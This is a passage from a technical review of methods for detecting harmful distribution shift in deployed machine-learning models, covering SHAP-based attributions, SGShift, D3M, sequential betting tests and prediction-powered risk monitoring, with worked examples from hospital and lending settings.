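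All of this was a retrospective simulation, although Lundberg and colleagues describe a model "deployed in a hospital" in their abstract. They present plots for three features, one of which they had deliberately altered. They propose no alarm threshold and report no false-alarm rate, but a team with 2,185 plots would need some rule for choosing which to examine.

Simpler checks might have found some of these problems. Counting blank fields at each hospital would probably have revealed the anaesthesia fault without any labels. Lundberg and colleagues point out that monitoring feature statistics would not reveal a swap of two equally busy rooms. This is true if the team checks each feature separately, but a joint test could detect a sudden change in the kind of surgery done in room 6. The faster ablations are the best argument for using labels, because the recorded inputs might not have changed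 at all.

A team with labels could also calculate the average signed error for each type of procedure. In the example, this would show that predictions for ablations are 80 minutes too long on average, whereas the loss attribution does not show whether they are too long or too short. However, loss attributions cover thousands of overlapping features in a single calculation.

### When the labels come late

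*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how delayed labels affect the monitoring of a simulated mental-health classifier whose performance gradually declines. An alarm goes off when precision has fallen by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each when labels were delayed by a week. Mental-health outcomes can take months or years to become known, and with delays that long the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

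In this case, label-free monitoring could not replace monitoring with labels. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three features with the highest Shapley values found no shift. A distance measure applied to all 22 features sometimes exceeded its threshold, even before the decline began, but these alarms did not correspond to the size of the shift.

### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, attributed a model's predictions, instead of its errors, to input features. Their study was also retrospective, but it covered a severe real shift, the first wave of COVID-19. They used 82,402 adult visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. Their model, also gradient-boosted trees, predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. It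 does so at triage, when staff assess how urgent the case is.

The researchers trained the model on the earliest 40,309 visits and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the UK's first lockdown and 4,726 from the lockdown period. The AUROC fell slightly but statistically significantly, from 0.856 before lockdown to 0.826 during it. Average precision rose, but only because a larger share of patients needed admission. When the researchers set the model to find 75% of admissions in both periods, it raised more false alarms during the pandemic, predicting admission for patients who then went home.

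For each visit, they divided each feature's absolute Shapley value by the sum of these values across all features. They then averaged each feature's share by week.

| Share of the attributions | Features | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rose | Respiration rate | Staff recorded vital signs more often, and more patients had respiratory illness |
| Rose | Mode of arrival | Far fewer people walked in with minor problems |
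| Rose | Detailed triage category | It recorded symptoms such as low blood oxygen |
| Fell | Main complaint, at registration and at triage | Staff used vague entries such as "unwell adult", because the system had no COVID-19 category at first |
| Fell | Number of existing illnesses | Not explained |

These results help explain what changed in the department. In the first few weeks of the pandemic, the attributions had shifted but the AUROC had not clearly fallen, so Duckworth and colleagues suggest using the attributions as an early trigger for retraining. However, simple counts of visits, walk-ins and recorded vital signs changed at about the same time. They also suggest that respiration rate could give early warning of an epidemic, because its share of the attributions peaked around the start of the flu season and again in March 2020, but two peaks at one hospital are weak evidence for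 this.

Shares can also mislead. Suppose three features have average attributions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first falls to zero. The shares of the other two rise from 40% and 20% to 67% and 33%, although the model uses them as before.

Duckworth and colleagues also argue that if performance falls while the attributions stay the same, the cause must be concept shift. Taly and Sato's XOR example is a counterexample, because its failure comes from a covariate shift. Changed attributions don't rule out concept shift either, since the two can occur together. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept shift.

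The hospital knows within hours whether a patient is admitted, so loss attributions would have been possible here too. They could have shown whether the model's greater reliance on respiration rate was reducing or increasing its errors.

A change in an important feature can affect some measures of performance much more than others. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on data from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Western Australia and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The patient's main complaint was the model's third most important feature, and its Population Stability Index exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. The AUROC still averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly above its original 0.860, but calibration got worse, and the error in the predicted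 number of beds needed each day rose from almost zero to 7.4. Retraining every three or six months kept this error between 4 and 4.5.

### SGShift: finding the features whose meaning changed

Loss attributions identify features that accompany a larger error, but the example with the faulty feature shows that they can also flag sound ones. A two-sample test on labelled data does not establish the cause of the error either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that such tests compare whole distributions and cannot directly test whether $p(y\mid x)$ has changed.

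Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, approach the problem by looking for the simplest correction that makes the old model work on the target data. They presented their method, SGShift, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps the source model $h_S$ fixed and adds a correction:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[Y\mid X]\bigr)=h_S(X)+\phi(X)^\top\delta .$$

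Here $\phi(X)$ usually contains just the standardised features, though it can include combinations of them, and $\delta$ contains one coefficient for each entry. The function $g$ sets the scale. For durations it can leave the values as they are, and for a yes-or-no label it converts probabilities to log-odds. SGShift estimates $\delta$ from labelled target cases by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\ell\bigl(h_S(x_i)+\phi(x_i)^\top\delta,\;y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_k|\delta_k| .$$

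The penalty $\lambda$ sets most coefficients to zero, and a nonzero coefficient suggests that the feature's relationship to the label has changed. In the ablation example, the ideal correction is −80 minutes for ablations and zero for everything else. Unlike the loss attribution, the correction gives both the direction and the size of the change, although the penalty shrinks the estimate somewhat toward zero.

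The method assumes that the difference between the source model and the true relationship in the new data depends on only a few features, though the source model can be of any complexity. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared error of $\hat\delta$ is at most of the order of $a\log K/n_t$, where $a$ is the number of truly nonzero coefficients out of $K$. If $a$ and $n_t$ stay the same, going from 33 features to 1,000 only about doubles the bound.

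But if the source model was already wrong on the source data, the correction may also fix those old mistakes, which would then be wrongly attributed to the shift. A second version, SGShift-A, therefore fits two corrections at once, one shared by source and target and one for the target only. It penalises the shared correction less, so that the old mistakes are fixed by that correction. This works only if the model makes roughly the same mistakes on both datasets.

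SGShift-K, a third version, aims to limit the number of features selected by mistake. For each feature, it generates a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the label. It selects a feature only if that feature contributes clearly more to the correction than its knockoff does, and it combines the results of several runs with different knockoffs.

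### How well SGShift finds them

To measure success, Lyu and colleagues needed to know which features had shifted. They took the inputs from three health datasets, on readmission of diabetes patients, hospital admission for COVID-19 and the cost of treating critically ill patients. They generated new labels with a model and changed the effect of randomly chosen features in the target. The table gives the AUC for ranking shifted features above unshifted ones when the source model and the label-generating model were of different types. "Many" means that more than 60% of the features had shifted.

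| Dataset and number of shifted features | Regression on model differences | WhyShift | Shapley differences | SGShift | SGShift-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes, few | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19, few | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Treatment cost, few | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes, many | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19, many | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
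| Treatment cost, many | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

All three competing methods train separate models on the source and target labels, then compare the models. WhyShift does this with a decision tree. The Shapley method is a version of the Explanation Shift Detector adapted to use labels, so these results are not evidence about the original detector, which uses no labels.

SGShift-K was the best method throughout, even when many features had shifted, while the basic version sometimes did slightly worse than its competitors. SGShift-K also needs few labels. On the treatment-cost data, it found more than half of the shifted features with 100 target cases, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, and more than 85% with 500 cases.

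The method can rank features well and still miss many shifted ones when it has to keep false discoveries low. With strict control of false discoveries and few shifted features, SGShift-K found 91% of the shifted features in the treatment-cost data but only 21% in the diabetes data, again with source models of a different type. A team should therefore not conclude that an unselected feature is unchanged.

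Lyu and colleagues also applied SGShift to the original labels. On the three health datasets, a correction using less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and sometimes a single feature was enough. In 87 cases where an income model from one US state did worse in another, every correction recovered 90% of the loss with less than half the features, and many needed less than 5%.

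Importance weighting never recovered more than 15% of the loss on the health data, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift alone cannot explain the drops. They also suspect that they had too few cases for the weighting to work well, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. A correction fitted to target labels can also repair a source model that was always inaccurate for people who are rare in the source data, even if $p(y\mid x)$ never changed.

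The COVID-19 dataset contains the most realistic shift. The source is 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022, and the target is 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. For every type of model, SGShift-K ranked respiratory failure first, with a negative coefficient, meaning that respiratory failure predicted hospital admission less strongly in the target data. This agrees with medical findings that Omicron infects the lungs less easily than the previous variant. In a second case study, on the autoimmune disease lupus, the method selected six genes to explain why a model trained on Europeans did worse on Asians. These genes are plausible explanations given earlier genetic studies, but Lyu and colleagues caution that SGShift tests for differences in prediction and does not identify biological causes.

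It also cannot distinguish a real change from a fault in the records. In the streaming example, the failed join reduced the share of leavers among users recorded as inactive from 50% to 20%. The ideal correction for recorded inactivity is about −1.4 on the log-odds scale, and it would be the same if the join had worked and greater loyalty among inactive users had caused the same drop.

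## Alarms for harmful shift with no labels and with a few

A monitoring team may not need an exact accuracy figure. Often it only needs to know whether performance has fallen far enough to justify retraining or withdrawing the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, treat this as a statistical test. Let $R_s$ and $R_t$ be the model's average loss on the source and target, for example its error rates, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest increase its owner will tolerate. The test should raise an alarm if

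$$R_t > R_s+\varepsilon$$

and otherwise stay silent, however much the inputs have changed.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the loss is within the tolerance. Power, or the detection rate, is the probability of an alarm when the loss exceeds the tolerance. The detection delay is the time, or number of cases, between the loss first exceeding the tolerance and the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use simulated data with two labels to show that a change in label proportions can be harmful or harmless. When the labels are easy to tell apart, cutting the share of label 1 from 70% to 30% raises the error of the best source classifier only from 2.1% to 3.0%. When the labels overlap more, raising the share from 25% to 75% increases the error from 12.7% to 26.0%, while cutting it from 25% to 10% lowers the error to 8.7%.

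Without labels, the identifiability problem still applies to this narrower goal. In the factory, the same sensor readings could mean that accuracy had fallen by 3 points or risen by 8. With a tolerance of 2 points, only the fall should trigger an alarm. But a detector that uses only the readings raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so if its power is 90%, its false-alarm rate is also 90%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the problem disappears because neither change should trigger an alarm.

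### D3M: disagreement as a warning

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposed a label-free detector called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). D3M is based on the idea that a model is less trustworthy on new cases if other models that fit the source data equally well would make different predictions. It has three steps.

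1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a bell curve for each logit instead of a single number. The deployed model predicts the label with the highest probability, averaged over these curves.

2. Take a batch of held-out source cases. For each case, draw logits from the curves, convert them to probabilities and draw a label at random with those probabilities. Record the share of cases where the drawn label differs from the model's prediction. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share. Doing the same for 1,000 batches shows how high the maximum usually gets without a shift. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th percentile of these maximums.

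3. Repeat the calculation on an equally large batch of unlabelled target cases, and raise an alarm if the maximum reaches the threshold.

The random draws stand in for alternative models, so nobody has to train any. They also make D3M depend heavily on the model's confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong would not set off an alarm. With the standard settings, the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is 1 minus the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident about every source case, and batches contain 50 cases. The average draw then disagrees with the model on 5 cases, and the maximum across 5,000 draws is typically about 14, or 28%. If confidence falls to 80% on the target, the maximum typically rises to about 21, or 42%, and D3M raises an alarm.

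### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised D3M, which searches all the models in some class that have no more source error than the deployed one. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if any of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. The false-alarm guarantee applies when no such model exists, a stricter condition than unchanged accuracy.

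To connect disagreement with accuracy, they assume that every input has one correct label and that this label has not changed. This is a strict form of covariate shift. If the true rule, which gives every input its correct label, is also in the class, a fall in accuracy implies more disagreement, because the true rule disagrees with the deployed model more often.

Their proof does not establish the reverse, because no real shift can satisfy its condition. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the source error and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs differs between source and target. But two fixed models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, so their disagreement can rise by at most $\kappa$.

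Suppose a model predicts whether a steel bracket will break under a given load. In the source data, no bracket breaks below 3 tonnes, every bracket breaks above 7, and there are no loads in between. The model's cut-off is 5 tonnes, but any cut-off between 3 and 7 would fit equally well. The target loads are spread evenly from 3 to 7 tonnes, and the true rule for when brackets break has not changed. A model with a cut-off of 7 disagrees with the deployed one on half of these loads, so the idealised D3M raises an alarm. The alarm is right if brackets really break at 7 tonnes, because accuracy has then fallen from 100% to 50%, but it is false if they break at 5, because accuracy is still 100%.

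A concept shift breaks the assumption of unchanged labels and causes the opposite failure, a missed alarm. If a new supplier's brackets break under any load but the loads stay the same, D3M, like any label-free detector, is no more likely to raise an alarm than before.

D3M can miss a fall in accuracy even when the correct labels are unchanged. It compares the highest disagreement on the target with the highest on the source, and these may come from different models. One model's disagreement may rise from source to target but still be lower than another model's disagreement on the source. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M has very low power in this case. A rise in disagreement of more than twice the source error rules this case out, but for a model with 10% source error, that means a rise of more than 20 percentage points.

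### Detection rates and false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The data changed from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach for a heart-disease model, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 for an image classifier, and to tissue images from a new hospital for a cancer detector (Camelyon17). The table shows the percentage of batches that set off an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 cases.

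| Detector | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Uncertainty of several networks | 13 | 64 | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

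Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree with the deployed one on each target batch. It did slightly better than D3M overall, but it needs the training data and further training after deployment. D3M needs neither, which is useful for a hospital that cannot keep patient data on the device running the model. With batches of 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on each of the three datasets.

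These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for high detection on the shifted data, which a monitoring team would not have in advance. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on source data, and left out the others. A team could apply this filter too, since it needs no target data. The results still varied a lot between the remaining runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 cases.

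One test of D3M on a harmless shift used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained to predict death within 14 days lost little or no performance over the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other detectors. The false alarm rates appear only in a chart. When the model was instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested with patients over 85 added, its performance fell clearly and every detector raised an alarm.

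One hospital dataset is little evidence about false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of a different detector, CALD. CALD monitors TabPFN and TabICL, networks that read a labelled table and predict new rows without further training. It briefly retrains the network's last layers so that predictions on the target data differ from the original ones, while predictions on some labelled source cases stay correct. If this is unusually easy, CALD raises an alarm. The test covered seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven that did not. The figures below are averages of the reported rates.

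| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Maximum confidence | 95% | 55% |
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

All of these detectors were set to a false-alarm rate of 5% without any shift. On one harmless dataset, accuracy had risen by 9 points, yet 12 of the 15 competing detectors raised an alarm almost every time. CALD raised no alarm there, but with TabICL it raised one almost every time on two other harmless datasets.

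The same paper explains why no detector of this kind can respond only to harmful shift. The change in accuracy depends on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model is wrong, and unlabelled data do not show where that region is. In the bracket example, testing a single bracket at 6 tonnes would show whether the cut-off was 5 or 7.

### Checking repeatedly

D3M's 10% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. A team that checks an independent batch every week would have a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changed. A Bonferroni correction for 52 checks would prevent this, but it makes each check much less sensitive and requires the team to fix the number of checks in advance.

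A sequential test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each labelled case that the model is wrong. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 15%. An error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower error rates, the gambler loses on average.

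By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The team can therefore check the total after every labelled case and raise an alarm once it reaches $10. This takes about 33 labelled cases if the true error rate is 30%, but even with the best choice of stakes it takes about 255 if the rate is 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise shows that the expected delay is longer when the increase in loss is smaller.

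Podkopaev and Ramdas use betting and related methods to compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the target loss, updated as labels arrive. With probability at least $1-\delta_T$, the bound is correct at every time $t$. The source loss is also uncertain, so they compute an upper bound $U_s$ for it that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta_S$. The test raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_s+\varepsilon.$$

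If both bounds are correct and the loss is within the tolerance, then $L_t\le R_t\le R_s+\varepsilon\le U_s+\varepsilon$, so there is no alarm. A false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, which has probability at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the test uses true labels.

In one experiment, a network trained on ordinary handwritten digits was monitored on altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the alterations shown, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change.

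When the target keeps changing, the test monitors the average loss since monitoring began, which can delay detection. If a model has an error rate of 10% for a year and then 30%, the average takes another four months to pass 15%. A team can react faster by starting a new test at regular intervals, but this removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If each test has false-alarm probability $\delta$, the guarantee is only that the first false alarm takes at least $1/\delta$ steps on average, or ten steps when $\delta=0.1$.

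*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to limit false alarms. The method detected covariate, label and temporal shifts in experiments. But the identifiability problem still applies if the true errors can diverge from the estimated ones while the inputs stay the same.

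### Correcting machine-made labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM) needs some true labels but gets additional information from unlabelled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start by having another model label all the cases. They then compare the deployed model's predictions with these machine-made labels, and use a few true labels to correct the result. With $N$ unlabelled cases $\tilde x_j$, $n$ labelled cases $x_i$, and machine-made labels $\tilde y$, the estimated loss is

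$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\bigr)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)-\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the machine-made labels imply an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 other cases with true labels, the error rate is 18% by the true labels and 13% by the machine-made ones. The machine-made labels understate the error by 5 points on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the machine-made labels are poor, because the same bias affects both sets of cases and cancels out.

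The quality of the machine-made labels affects the precision of the estimate. The model is wrong on 36 of the 200 cases by the true labels and on 26 by the machine-made labels. The standard error depends on how many cases the model gets wrong by both sets of labels.

| Cases wrong by both kinds of label | Standard error of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 26 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 3.6 points |
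| True labels only, without correction | 2.7 points |

With 20 shared errors, the 95% interval runs from about 12.4% to 21.6%. If the source error was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the estimate of 17% is above the 15% limit, but the interval extends below it, so the evidence is too weak for an alarm. With the machine-made labels, the 200 true labels are about as informative as 270 would be alone. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would still take more than 1,000 true labels.

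With 5 shared errors, about as many as chance would produce, the correction makes the estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both machine-made terms by a factor $\eta$, chosen from earlier data. If the machine-made labels are uninformative, $\eta$ is close to zero and the method relies on the true labels alone. With 20 shared errors, the best value is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 17.3% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

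PPRM uses these estimates in the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas and has the same false-alarm guarantee. However, a corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this wider range loosens the bound. PPRM is faster only if the machine-made labels reduce the variance enough to compensate.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and a total false-alarm limit of 25%. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and used a deeper network to make the labels. The average loss passed the allowed level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A test without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

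The deployed model can also supply the machine-made labels, but counting errors is then useless because its predictions always match its own labels. A squared loss based on the model's confidence avoids this problem. With that loss, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

In the second experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. PPRM raised the alarm between steps 450 and 509, depending on which larger model made the labels. GPT-4.1's labels gave the earliest alarm, cutting the delay after step 280 by about a third, from about 250 steps to 170. False alarms stayed below their chosen limit throughout.

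### Late and selective labels

D3M's guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift that a team cannot check without target labels. PPRM's guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population and period as the unlabelled ones. A team can meet this requirement by choosing at random which cases to label, provided it can obtain labels for those cases.

When labels arrive late, the sequential test with true labels remains valid, but it measures the model's performance at the time of the predictions. A bank that waits 120 days for disputes learns how well its fraud model worked four months ago. Combining those old labels with today's unlabelled payments would not bring the estimate up to date, because the correction for errors in the machine-made labels would still come from the old labels. In the example, the machine-made labels understated the error by 5 points.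 If a new type of fraud has since increased that gap to 13 points and the machine-made labels still imply an error of 12%, the estimate stays at 17% while the true error is 25%.

Zhang and colleagues also consider labels that arrive only at some steps, such as every tenth. For the steps in between, they use a label-free bound that requires assumptions about how well a substitute score identifies errors, so the guarantee depends on these assumptions as well as on random labelling.

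Selective labels are a harder problem because the missing labels never arrive. Suppose a lender grants 60% of applications and refuses the 40% that its model expects to default. If 10% of the granted loans default and 30% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the model's true error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The error estimated from machine-made labels is 9% for granted loans and 15% for refused ones, or 11.4% overall. The lender has true labels only for granted loans, where the machine-made labels understate the error by 1 point. PPRM therefore adds 1 point to the overall estimate, giving 12.4%. More labels from granted loans would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

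The lender could monitor only the loans it grants, for which PPRM's estimate would be right on average. To learn about the applications it would refuse, it could grant a random 5% of them and count each of these loans 20 times. This removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 1,000 applications, only 20 of the 400 that the model would refuse receive a loan, and the standard error of the estimated overall error rate is about 4 percentage points.
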